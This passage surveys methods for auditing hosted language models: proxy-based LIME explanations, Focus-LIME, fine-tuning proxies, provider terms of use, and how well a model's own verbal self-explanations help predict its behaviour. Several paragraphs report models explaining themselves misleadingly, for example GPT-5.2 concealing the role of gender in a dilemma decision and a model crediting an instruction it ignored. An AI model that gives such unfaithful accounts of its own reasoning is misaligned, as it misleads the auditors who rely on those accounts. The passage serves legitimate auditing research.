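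Models can rely on different features even when they are much more alike than a hosted model and its proxy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 small networks with the same design and data, changing only random elements such as the starting weights. Networks with similar accuracy could predict the same class for the same input yet differ in which features received the most credit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same feature received positive credit in one model and negative credit in another, although the models were nearly equally accurate.

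Language models may vary less than this between training runs. Maiorca and colleagues compared ten versions of a 410-million-weight model that differed only in the random seed, and each version's attention pattern correlated at 0.94 with the average of the others. The correlation was 0.78 for models with 14 million weights.

Apicella and colleagues also warn that different attributions do not prove that models have different internal mechanisms. Gorbett and colleagues note that models can produce identical outputs by different internal routes, so even a perfect match between attributions would describe only how outputs depend on inputs, not the mechanisms that produce them.

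### How high fidelity and low overlap can both be true

Liu and colleagues' explanations predict the target well, while Rai's models have few top words in common. These results are compatible because two linear formulas with very different coefficients can predict the same labels. Suppose a review reads "great, funny, moving" and each surrogate predicts "positive" if the coefficients of the words present add up to more than 0.5.

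| Word | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| "funny" | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "moving" | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Under both formulas, no single word is enough, but any two are. The two formulas therefore label each of the eight possible copies identically and have equal fidelity to any target. Yet "moving" ranks last in one explanation and ties for first in the other, and the explanations' top-two pairs have only one of the three words in common.

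Two models are likely to reach the same answer from different evidence whenever an input contains more evidence than the answer requires, as many reviews do. Fidelity can also be high because the target rarely changes its answer. However, comparing the models' top three words can exaggerate a small difference between them. If the third and fourth words have coefficients of 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change in either can alter the list.

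The two studies also used different models. Rai's team fine-tuned each Llama model for its task, while Liu's team prompted general-purpose models. The published results are therefore compatible both with proxies that rely on much the same words as their targets and with proxies that only reach the same labels.

### Which audit questions need which likeness

An auditor who uses a proxy to predict how a target model would respond to a changed input needs the two models to give the same answers on the changes in question. For example, the auditor may want to know whether a bank's model would still refuse an application if the applicant lived at a different postcode. Testing a single change on the target directly is simpler and takes two queries. A proxy is more useful when there are thousands of possible changes, because it can produce a shortlist to test on the target.

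To answer questions about the reasons for a decision, the local model must rely on features in the same way as the target. An auditor might ask which feature counted most towards a refusal, or whether postcode counted for more than income. Two models could refuse the same applicant, one because of a low income and the other because of a missed payment. If the bank used one model to explain the other's refusal, the applicant might spend a year fixing the wrong problem. An agreement rate measured on ordinary applications also can't rule out a flaw found only in the target.

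A proxy must resemble the target even more closely for its attributions to match in size. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's probability for the full input and for the empty one, so a more confident proxy will usually produce larger numbers. Rai and colleagues found that confidence varied considerably with model size. On the sentence pairs, the 70B model's average confidence was 80% and the 7B model's was 85%, although the smaller model was less accurate. If an auditor finds that the postcode lowered a proxy's probability of approval by 12 points, they can't assume it lowered the target's by the same amount.

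### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would compare a proxy's explanation with a repeated explanation of the target. For each input, an experimenter would make two independent sets of altered copies and use each set to explain both models. Comparing the target's two explanations would give the ceiling for agreement. Comparing the proxy's explanation from each set with the target's from the other set would give the result. Counting how often the two models give the same copy the same label would measure how alike they are on altered inputs.

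If the experimenter compares attributions by their correlation, a standard formula can correct for noise:

corrected correlation = r(target, proxy) / √( r(target, target) · r(proxy, proxy) )

If the target and proxy correlate at 0.5, the target's two explanations at 0.7 and the proxy's two at 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5 / √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.67. Random sampling would then account for only part of the difference between the models.

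The experimenter also has to decide which output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same attribution method gives different maps for the same model and reply depending on whether the question concerns the next token or the prompt's influence on the reply. A task with a fixed set of labels avoids this problem. Some inputs should contain two separate cues, each sufficient for the answer, such as an application with both a low income and a missed payment. Such inputs make it easiest for models to agree for different reasons.

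Much of this requires no new queries for the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Their XLLM-Bench dataset has 1,000 copies of each input, and anyone could split these in half and fit an explanation to each half for each model. Those models are now old, however. On GPT-6.2 Astra, with the prompts assumed earlier, two sets of 1,000 copies for each of 100 inputs would cost about $2,300, or half that at the batch price. A large open model would be a useful second target because it supplies probabilities.

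If the proxy matched the target about as well as the target matched itself, Rai's low scores would seem to come from noisy explanations or older models, and proxy explanations could be used to answer questions about the target's reasons. If the models agreed on nearly all the altered copies but the corrected correlation stayed low, a proxy could predict the target's answers without being a reliable guide to its reasons. If they often disagreed on the altered copies, the premise itself would be at fault, and agreement on the original input would be a poor reason to trust the explanation.

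## Two ways to bring a cheap explanation closer to the target

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) came close to running the missing experiment in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far each removal shifted the balance between "yes" and "no". For a typical pair of one open and one hosted model, one model's shifts accounted for 40% of the variation in the other's. When they removed single words instead, the figure fell to 13%. Random variation explains little of this disagreement. Even for GPT-4o, the hosted model with the least repeatable results, the shifts had a correlation of 0.95 between runs.

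A small open model therefore predicts fairly well which sentences influence a hosted model's output, but it predicts the influential words poorly. An analyst can use the proxy only to find the important sentences and pay for queries to the target to complete the explanation, or train the proxy to behave more like the target.

### Letting the proxy choose where to look

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as the main study of proxy explanations, introduces the first approach to address a problem with long documents. Suppose a user asks GPT-4o whether a 6,000-word contract specifies the law that governs it, and wants to know which words decided the answer.

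Ordinary LIME would have to estimate 6,000 coefficients from 1,000 copies. Each word appears in about half the copies, so its coefficient is roughly the average output of the 500 copies with the word minus that of the 500 without it. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, this difference has a standard error of about 0.02. Chance alone would give about a hundred irrelevant words a coefficient above 0.04, and a word like "Illinois" with a true effect of 0.04 would be hard to distinguish from them. Liu and colleagues call this "attribution dilution".

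Focus-LIME reduces the number of coefficients before it queries the target:

1. Split the document into paragraphs, run LIME on the proxy with each paragraph as one unit, and keep the paragraphs that rank highest.
2. Split those paragraphs into sentences and repeat, until the surviving text is short enough.
3. Freeze everything else. The discarded text stays in the document, unchanged in every copy.
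4. Make copies in which each surviving word has a 50% chance of removal, and send them to the target.
5. Fit LIME's linear formula to the target's answers, with one coefficient for each surviving word.

If 100 words remain, 1,000 copies provide ten answers per coefficient instead of one for every six coefficients. The copies are also almost intact contracts, so the text sent to the target is less damaged.

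Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift from "replacement" to "guidance", because the final numbers come from the target. They concede that generating the whole explanation with a proxy, as they had proposed, "inherently risks the unfaithfulness of the explanations". Their fidelity results for shorter inputs still stand, however.

### Results on contracts and scientific papers

The main test used yes-or-no questions about contracts from CUAD, a collection annotated by lawyers, and about scientific papers from Qasper. Liu and colleagues scored the explanations with AOPC, deleting up to 100 of the highest-ranked words. The proxy in the table is Qwen3-30B-A3B.

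| Target and documents | LIME on the target | LIME on the proxy | Focus-LIME, proxy narrows | Focus-LIME, target narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| DeepSeek V3, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.524 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek V3, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.273 |

Using the proxy to narrow the text lowered the score by at most 0.011, and in one case the score was higher with the proxy. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

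The pure proxy explanations scored zero even with 10,000 copies each, ten times as many as ordinary LIME had. LIME also scored zero on the target. Both methods had too few copies for so many words, so the proxy's score doesn't show that it relied on different words from the target. A fair comparison of replacement with guidance would have let the proxy narrow the text and then score the remaining words too. The researchers didn't test this, so the better evidence for guidance is the weak agreement on single words that Chlenski and colleagues found.

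In a second test, Liu and colleagues narrowed film reviews that averaged 228 words and improved the deletion score by 11.4%. This probably overstates the benefit, because they measured the score at each stage of narrowing and reported the best stage, which would tend to produce a gain even if the stages differed only by chance.

They also compared the words that Focus-LIME ranked highest for GPT-4o with the passages that lawyers had highlighted in the contracts. When Focus-LIME picked twice as many words as the lawyers had, it included 91% of theirs. A discarded word can't appear in the ranking, so the narrowing must have kept at least 91% of the highlighted words on average. However, the lawyers' highlights don't show which words GPT-4o relied on.

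### What guidance costs

Focus-LIME makes a direct explanation of a long document usable, but the explanation is still expensive because the target has to process the frozen text in every copy. A 6,000-word contract is roughly 8,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies would cost about $20 on GPT-4o and $64 on GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting any reasoning tokens. Caching would lower the cost, because the copies are identical up to the first sentence that isn't frozen. If that sentence is halfway through the contract, the Astra cost falls to about $34.

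The proxy saves only the queries that the target would otherwise need to narrow the text. With 1,000 copies for the paragraphs and another 1,000 for the sentences, narrowing with the target would raise the total from 1,000 queries to 3,000, so the proxy would save two-thirds of them. But an analyst who used five copies per unit would need only 450 queries to narrow 60 paragraphs and then 30 sentences. The proxy would then save less than a third of the total, far less than the tenfold saving from replacing the target altogether.

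### If the proxy discards the wrong passage

The proxy may discard the passage the target relied on. The target's numbers would still be accurate, but they would cover only words that hardly affected its answer.

Chlenski and colleagues measured how often the same sentence most influenced the answers of both Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o. The rate was 82% for the third of questions on which Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, and 47% for the rest. A rule that picked the sentence sharing the most words with the question got 63% in the first group, so some of the proxy's success required no language model.

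Keeping more sentences lowers the risk. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) had already used a small model to discard text before a large one scored the rest. The top ten sentences chosen by its 8-billion-weight Llama model included 85% of those that mattered most to a 70-billion-weight one. Proxies found about 90% when they kept half of the text. Both models were from the Llama family, so a proxy from another company might miss more.

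Duplicated evidence can cause a different error. If the contract specifies the governing law twice and only one clause survives, the target can still get the answer from the other clause, which is frozen, no matter which words the analyst removes. Every coefficient will be close to zero, even though the surviving clause would have been enough on its own.

Two extra queries, which aren't part of Focus-LIME, would catch many of these failures. The analyst first sends the target the document with the surviving text removed. If the answer stays the same, the discarded text contains enough evidence for it. The analyst then sends only the surviving text, to see whether it is enough to produce the original answer. If either check fails, the analyst can remove each of the 60 paragraphs in turn, which would add only 60 queries to the 1,000 already planned.

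The analyst can also use the proxy to decide how much of the text to keep, and should keep more when the proxy's answer doesn't depend strongly on any one sentence. The proxy's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for measuring this dependence. Chlenski and colleagues tested confidence on twelve pairs of models, and more confident answers did not come with better agreement on the top sentence in any of them.

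### Training the proxy on the target's answers

An analyst can bring a proxy slightly closer to the target without any training by using it to explain the target's own reply. In *RoPE-LIME* (2026), the large model answers once, and a small open model then calculates how probable that answer is for each altered input. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether two free-text replies count as the same. But the probabilities still come from the small model, and may depend on different words than the large model's would.

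Training could change those responses. In the main study, Liu and colleagues suggest "lightweight fine-tuning" of the proxy for tasks that require heavy reasoning, but leave it to future work. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and the lightweight kind adjusts only a small number of weights.

For an audit of loan decisions, the analyst would collect typical applications, make altered copies of them and record the target's answer to each. Training would then adjust the proxy to reduce

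loss = −Σ p(y | z) · log q(y | z)

where p is the target's probability of answer y to copy z, q is the proxy's, and the sum runs over all copies and answers. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The altered copies are essential. In the "not bad" example, Model B already matches the target on the full phrase, so training on that phrase alone would give it no error to correct. The difference between the two models would appear only on a copy that reads "bad".

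Training on labels alone could even make the probabilities worse. Model C gave "not" a 0.1 probability of being positive, while the target gave it 0.4. If the target always returns its more likely label, "negative", training will push Model C's 0.1 towards zero. If the target's answers are sampled at random instead, "positive" will come up 40% of the time, which avoids this bias, but the analyst will need more answers.

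Before using the trained proxy, the analyst should compare its attributions with direct explanations of inputs left out of training. A higher rate of matching answers wouldn't be enough, since training optimises for it.

### What imitation has achieved so far

Auditors trained imitations of closed systems before large language models existed. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trained a transparent model to reproduce the scores of systems such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It trained a second transparent model on the real outcomes and compared the two. It also found that the public data on COMPAS probably lacked at least one important input. An imitation trained on such data can attribute the effect of a missing factor to another factor correlated with it.

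More recent studies have produced close imitations on narrow tasks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried clinical risk models and built formulas to imitate them. The average error was 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a two-billion-weight language model to reproduce a statistical model's estimates of how a factor affects individual students. When the training estimates were accurate, it reproduced the pattern with a correlation above 0.90 and ranked the important variables perfectly. Both studies imitated systems that use a fixed list of variables, which is easier than imitating a language model's response to free text.

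*Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) trains a small classifier to imitate language models. The classifier compares each sentence with typical examples, so a reader can see what led to its decision. With 128 training texts, it usually matched the target's label 80–85% of the time, and it improved little beyond 512. The full method uses information from inside the target, but leaving that out lowered the match rate by less than one percentage point. These rates are for complete texts, but a proxy for LIME also has to match the target on texts with missing words, which may take more training data.

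Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, trained a small network on a target's replies to identify which sentences in a prompt influenced a given sentence in the reply. They scored the network by how much better the target reproduced that sentence from the chosen prompt sentences alone than from the prompt without them. When they compared the original and reproduced sentences by logical implication, the network scored 0.11 for one target and 0.23 for another, slightly below LIME's 0.13 and 0.25. When they compared them by similarity, it scored 0.02 for both targets, compared with 0.30 for LIME.

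Training took 20,000 queries, and Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it saves queries after 20 prompts, because LIME needs 1,000 for each. But their prompts averaged only about 15 sentences. With five to ten copies per sentence, LIME would need 75 to 150 queries per prompt, and training would save queries only after about 130 to 270 prompts.

### Whether the provider allows it

Training on a hosted model's answers can breach the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using output to develop models that compete with its products, "except for a Permitted Exception", and prohibits reverse engineering. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow customers to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, if they don't distribute them. A proxy that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals, and stays on the auditor's machines, appears to qualify. But the same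 terms prohibit "model extraction", and a provider could argue that a close imitation is a form of it. The limit on distribution is also a problem for an auditor who wants to publish the proxy so that others can check the findings.

Anthropic's terms are stricter. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms that prohibits customers from duplicating the service, or from training competing models without express approval. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, contain the same clause. An audit tool might not compete with Claude, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which summarises a separate document, describes a broader ban on training other AI models on outputs without prior authorisation. An auditor who wants to train a proxy on Claude's answers should therefore get written permission first, which may be difficult if Anthropic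 is being audited.

Focus-LIME avoids the problem because it doesn't train the proxy on the target's answers.

### When each is worth the cost

Focus-LIME suits small numbers of long documents whose exact wording matters, such as disputed contracts. A one-sentence film review has little to narrow down, so a direct explanation is simpler. Focus-LIME is also a poor choice for thousands of inputs, because each one still needs a full set of target queries.

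Training suits a large audit of one narrow task, particularly when an untrained proxy often disagrees with the target. Suppose that 20,000 training queries raised agreement from 70% to 85%. On GPT-6.2 Astra, at the earlier estimate of $11.56 per direct explanation, the queries would cost $231. An audit of 5,000 inputs would then need 750 fewer direct explanations, saving about $8,700. The queries would pay for themselves after about 133 inputs, although the cost of training and testing the proxy would raise that number. The improvement in agreement is hypothetical, because nobody has published a test of a fine-tuned proxy on this task.

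A trained proxy can also go out of date. Chlenski and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times and got identical results, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier, apparently because the hosted model had changed. An analyst can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred of the training queries and resending them to the target before each new round of explanations.

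## Explanations in words, by the model itself or by another

An auditor can also skip the perturbed copies and ask the target to explain its answer in words. This takes one call, and the explanation can describe combinations such as "not bad", which a list of numbers can't. On GPT-6.2 Astra, with the 800-token prompt and 128 hidden tokens assumed earlier, a 135-word explanation would cost about two cents, compared with $11.56 for a direct explanation.

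The explanation may be wrong, however. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a word problem about a girl and her mother assembling a 360-piece puzzle. They asked for the time in hours, and also for a smaller number than the calculation produced. The model ignored the second request and answered "1" in all five runs. When asked which part of the prompt had most influenced the number, it named the request it had ignored. Removing that request changed none of the five answers, while removing the instruction to answer in hours changed all of them.

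A cheap local model could write the explanation instead, from the target's input and answer alone. This would save at most two cents per input, or about $94 for 5,000 inputs, so cost is rarely a good reason to do it. A local explainer is more useful when the auditor has records of past decisions but no access to the model that made them. It also gives a second account that doesn't depend on how the provider has trained the target to describe itself. How good that account can be depends partly on whether the privileged access hypothesis is true, which is that a model can explain its own behaviour better than another model can.

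### How much an explanation helps a predictor

Researchers can test a written explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model has refused a loan application, and a predictor has to guess its decisions on 100 altered versions. The predictor can be a person or another language model. With only the original application and the refusal to go on, it gets 70 right. With the model's explanation as well, it gets 79 right. The simulatability gain is the difference, nine percentage points:

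simulatability gain = A(with) − A(without)

Here A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. The normalised gain divides this difference by the accuracy that was still available to gain:

normalised gain = [A(with) − A(without)] / [1 − A(without)]

In the example, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A better predictor that went from 90% correct to 93% would gain only three points but have the same normalised gain. A score of 100% means the explanation made every prediction correct, zero means it didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Fidelity isn't corrected for guessing in this way.

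### What a model's own explanations add

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this gain for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. For most tasks, the altered version was another real record that differed in one or two features. The five language models that made the predictions therefore read complete, realistic descriptions instead of text with missing words. The study used 7,000 pairs of records.

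The explanations made the predictors more accurate for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11% to 37% of the available improvement. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%.

The explanations helped stronger predictors less. They raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when Qwen3-32B made the predictions, but by only five when GPT-5 mini did. GPT-5 mini was right 77.9% of the time without an explanation, while Qwen3-32B was right 76.9% of the time with one, although GPT-5 mini's figure comes from fewer predictions. An auditor might therefore gain as much from using a stronger predictor as from adding an explanation.

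Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations improved both groups' predictions. Among the language models, the average gain was about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so gains from different studies aren't directly comparable.

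Most of the predictable behaviour remains unexplained. Some of a model's answers are random, so even a perfect predictor would get some wrong. Mayne and colleagues repeatedly sampled two open models and estimated that the highest possible normalised gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for each.

Some explanations are also misleading. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", but the count seems to include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without them. The percentage is therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation turned five correct predictions into five errors.

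One example would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for discrimination. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to let the car continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The explanation didn't mention the victims' gender, even though gender had changed the decision.

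Explanations helped predictors least on these moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. Concealment of sensitive characteristics was not a general pattern. In the income data, misleading explanations became more common with changes to education, but not with changes to race, sex or age.

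### When another model writes the explanation

An explanation can improve predictions without containing any self-knowledge. It might point out that chest pain is a sign of heart disease, which any competent model would take into account. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. That model was explaining its own answer, so its explanation closely resembles one from a proxy that has passed the same-answer check.

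The table gives the normalised gains, using the three best models from each family (Gemini had only two).

| Target's family | Target's own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

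The targets' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, and even the largest advantage, for the GPT-5 family, amounts to only about 1.2 percentage points of predictive accuracy.

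The advantage of a model's own explanations can be larger between particular models. When the researchers swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at four levels of reasoning, the target's own explanations did better by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and the other model's explanations kept 72% to 90% of the gain. In one case, both models predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time in the job, while Claude cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. For an altered version of the employee, with more education and a longer time in the job, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted the target's answer when they had its own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

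Part of the remaining gain may have little to do with the reasons the explanations give. Without an explanation, the predictors often predicted a change that didn't happen. When the target kept its answer, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time, and the targets' own explanations reduced this to 18%. Any text that made the original answer sound well founded might have a similar effect. Comparing the results with a rule that always predicts the original answer would show how much the explanations add beyond making the predictors favor that answer.

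A target's own explanation can have an advantage even without introspection, because a model that works through the question again when it writes an explanation will tend to weigh the evidence in its usual way, without consulting any record of how it first decided. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. When the explanation comes first, the model uses it as part of the text from which it produces its answer, so the explanation can influence the decision as well as describe it. If a bank's system returns only a decision, an auditor who asks the same model to explain itself first may therefore get a different decision.

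### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a much larger advantage after training. In the experiment most relevant to a closed model, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. They trained two models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and what it would change to. One was a copy of Qwen3-8B and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, a similarly sized model from another company. A prediction counted as an exact match only if both parts were right.

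The trained copy of Qwen got 83.4% of its predictions exactly right, the trained Llama model 58.1%, and untrained Qwen 8.9%. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in fewer than 9% of cases, although the researchers had built the test so that about half the answers would change. A model that nearly always predicts "no change" should still get far more than 9% of such a test right, so the low score may also partly reflect a failure to use the required format.

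A copy of the target, Qwen, has an advantage in predicting what Qwen would answer without the hint, because it can draw on the same knowledge and make the same mistakes. Llama has to learn which wrong answers Qwen tends to choose. Predicting an answer this way doesn't require knowing the reasons behind it.

The result is less encouraging for an auditor who asks a hosted model to explain itself, because the model hasn't had this training. Zeng and colleagues found a similar blind spot in two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predicted that adding a short, misleading statement to an arithmetic problem wouldn't change their usual answer from 623 to 622, but it did in nine out of ten runs for one model and all ten for the other.

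The trained Llama model, by contrast, explained Qwen far better than the untrained Qwen explained itself, so in this experiment training on the target's behaviour helped more than being the target model. On the simpler question of whether the answer would change, the trained Llama scored 70.5 on a measure that balances both outcomes, compared with 44.4 for untrained Qwen.

### Why the experiments disagree

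Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour and that of other models, but found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions, and measured skill as the improvement over a dummy predictor. On one task, Qwen3-8B predicted how often a change to a prompt would alter Llama 3.1 8B's answer better than Llama itself did.

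In a second pair of models, each model did predict its own behaviour better than the other model could. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour with a skill of 0.129, while GPT-OSS-20B predicted Qwen's with a skill of 0.067. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.125 when predicting itself, and Qwen scored 0.085 when predicting GPT-OSS-20B. All four scores are low, given a maximum of 1.

| Study | Training of the explainer | What the explainer does | Advantage of the target itself |
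|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | None for this purpose | Writes an explanation that another model uses to make predictions | Small, in all five families |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning on correct explanations | Predicts the answer without a hint | Large |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on the target's behaviour | Predicts how often a change alters the answer | Present in one pair of models, absent in another |

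Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Li's explainers had to name the new answer, so a detailed match with the target's knowledge helped. Zeng's had to estimate how often an answer would change, which a model may be able to do from general knowledge of what confuses language models. In that case, greater capability could make up for not being the target.

The explainers also had different kinds of access. In two of their three experiments, Li and colleagues gave the explainer information from inside the target, which an auditor of a hosted model can't obtain. The hint experiment used only text, but an explainer that starts as a copy of the target still has the target's weights. An auditor could get something similar only if the provider offered fine-tuning of the audited model.

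Skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to another. Zeng and colleagues ran the two hint-trained models released by Li's team on a broader test of predicting a model's output, and both scored nearly 0.4 below the dummy predictor. The models that Zeng's team trained for that task scored 0.03 and 0.10 above it. An explainer that does well on hints may therefore be useless for questions about loan decisions.

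An explainer's similarity to the target may also matter more than whether it is the target itself. In one of the experiments that used internal information, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's internal features about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. Qwen3-8B did worse, and so did the much larger Llama 3.1 70B by most measures. This suggests an auditor should look for an open model from the same family as the hosted one, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS for one of its GPT models. Mayne's swap didn't test whether this would help, since it excluded explainers from the target's family.

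### Reasoning that carries over to another model

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and this text can serve as an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared it with other kinds of explanation for three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each model answered two questions about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted the model's second answer, with or without an explanation of the first.

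| Explanation of the first answer | Increase in exact predictions of the second |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence, found by perturbation | 10 to 17 points |
| The model's explanation after answering | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential word or short phrase, found by perturbation | −1 to 1 point |

For the second and fourth rows, the researchers used a fixed template to put attributions into words. Naming a sentence helped far more than naming a word, which fits Chlenski's finding that models agree much better on influential sentences than on influential words. An ordinary explanation given after the answer helped less than naming the sentence found by experiment. An auditor who can afford the queries may therefore learn more from a sentence-level attribution than from asking the target model to explain its answer.

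The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain. Some of the gain may come from reasoning that happens to contain the answer to the second question. In one published example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included a statement that the passage didn't mention such an office. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite on their own tasks, where the Qwen models' short explanations were more useful than their much longer reasoning.

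Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and of the other two models by an average of 18.2. Those two models' own reasoning improved predictions of them by an average of 20.3 points, so Llama's reasoning kept about 90% of the benefit, close to the share kept in Mayne's swap. The drop from 24.0 to 18.2 is larger, about a quarter, because the other two models were also harder to explain with their own reasoning.

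One model's reasoning can also change another model's answers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, then gave that reasoning to a second model as if it were the second model's own. On 100 medical calculation problems, five open models gave the same answer 25% of the time without shared reasoning and up to 66% of the time with it. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers.

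Reasoning from a weaker model can make a stronger model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the problems right with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a model of 1.5 billion weights. The smaller model's reasoning affected GPT-OSS-20B's answers, but it couldn't have described how GPT-OSS-20B would have decided on its own. An auditor therefore shouldn't test a local model's explanation by showing it to the target model and checking whether the target agrees, because reading the explanation may cause the agreement.

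People's approval is an equally poor test of fidelity. In a small survey by Pal and colleagues, 15 researchers tended to give higher ratings to reasoning that led more models to agree, although the survey compared only four sources of reasoning. A persuasive explanation can therefore score well with both people and models while misrepresenting the target.

### A small local explainer

Mayne's results indirectly indicate how well a small model could explain a large one. The main swap included at least one small explainer, because the Gemma family had only four models and the smallest two have 1 and 4 billion weights. A second version appears to have added the four weakest models in the study, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. In that version, the normalised gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 31.7% to 31.5%.

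That swap would have had 11 outside explainers at first and 15 after the addition. If they all counted equally, the average gain from the four small models must have been about 31%:

(15 × 31.5 − 11 × 31.7) / 4 ≈ 31

Small models probably counted for less, because they contributed only when they gave the same answer as the target. Halving their weight still gives about 30%, compared with 35.9% for GPT-5's own explanations. The study doesn't report small explainers separately, so this is a rough inference from rounded averages, but it suggests that an explainer's size may matter little on such tasks.

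The same four models explained themselves poorly, with gains of only 11% to 24%. Their decisions may have been too erratic to explain well. If so, an explanation that lists the sensible evidence for an answer could be a better guide to GPT-5's decisions than to those of the small model that wrote it. But it would be a poor guide wherever GPT-5 relied on something less sensible, which is what an auditor most wants to find.

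These results apply only when the local model reaches the target's answer independently. If an auditor shows it the answer and asks for reasons, it may have to justify an answer it wouldn't have given, and it could invent a respectable justification for a discriminatory refusal. None of these studies tests an untrained small model in that situation, or covers long documents or free-text answers as long as a hosted model typically produces.

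A local explainer can be trained on the target's behaviour, as Li's Llama model was. Zeng and colleagues used just over a thousand examples per task for Llama. That small number makes the method affordable, but building each example requires querying the target repeatedly. The provider's restrictions on training with its outputs would apply here too.

For now, an auditor with access to the target should first ask it for its own explanation, which costs little and is usually slightly better than a local model's. The local model's explanation is still worth adding because it can suggest other factors to test. If the target's explanation for a refusal cites low income and the local model's cites the postcode, the auditor can change each in turn and see which affects the target's decision. Zeng and colleagues likewise treat models' reports about themselves as hypotheses to check. When they gave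 such reports to an automated auditor looking for misbehaviour, it found slightly more in two of the open models, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

Testing a small explainer properly would be inexpensive. A researcher could take 100 loan applications, make 20 realistic changes to each and send all 2,000 versions to GPT-6.2 Astra for about $23. A separate model would then predict Astra's decisions with no explanation, with Astra's own explanation and with one from a small local model. The comparison should include a rule that always repeats the original decision. It should also report results separately for applications that the local model would have decided differently from Astra, because the existing swaps leave those out.

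## Faults a substitute model can and cannot reveal

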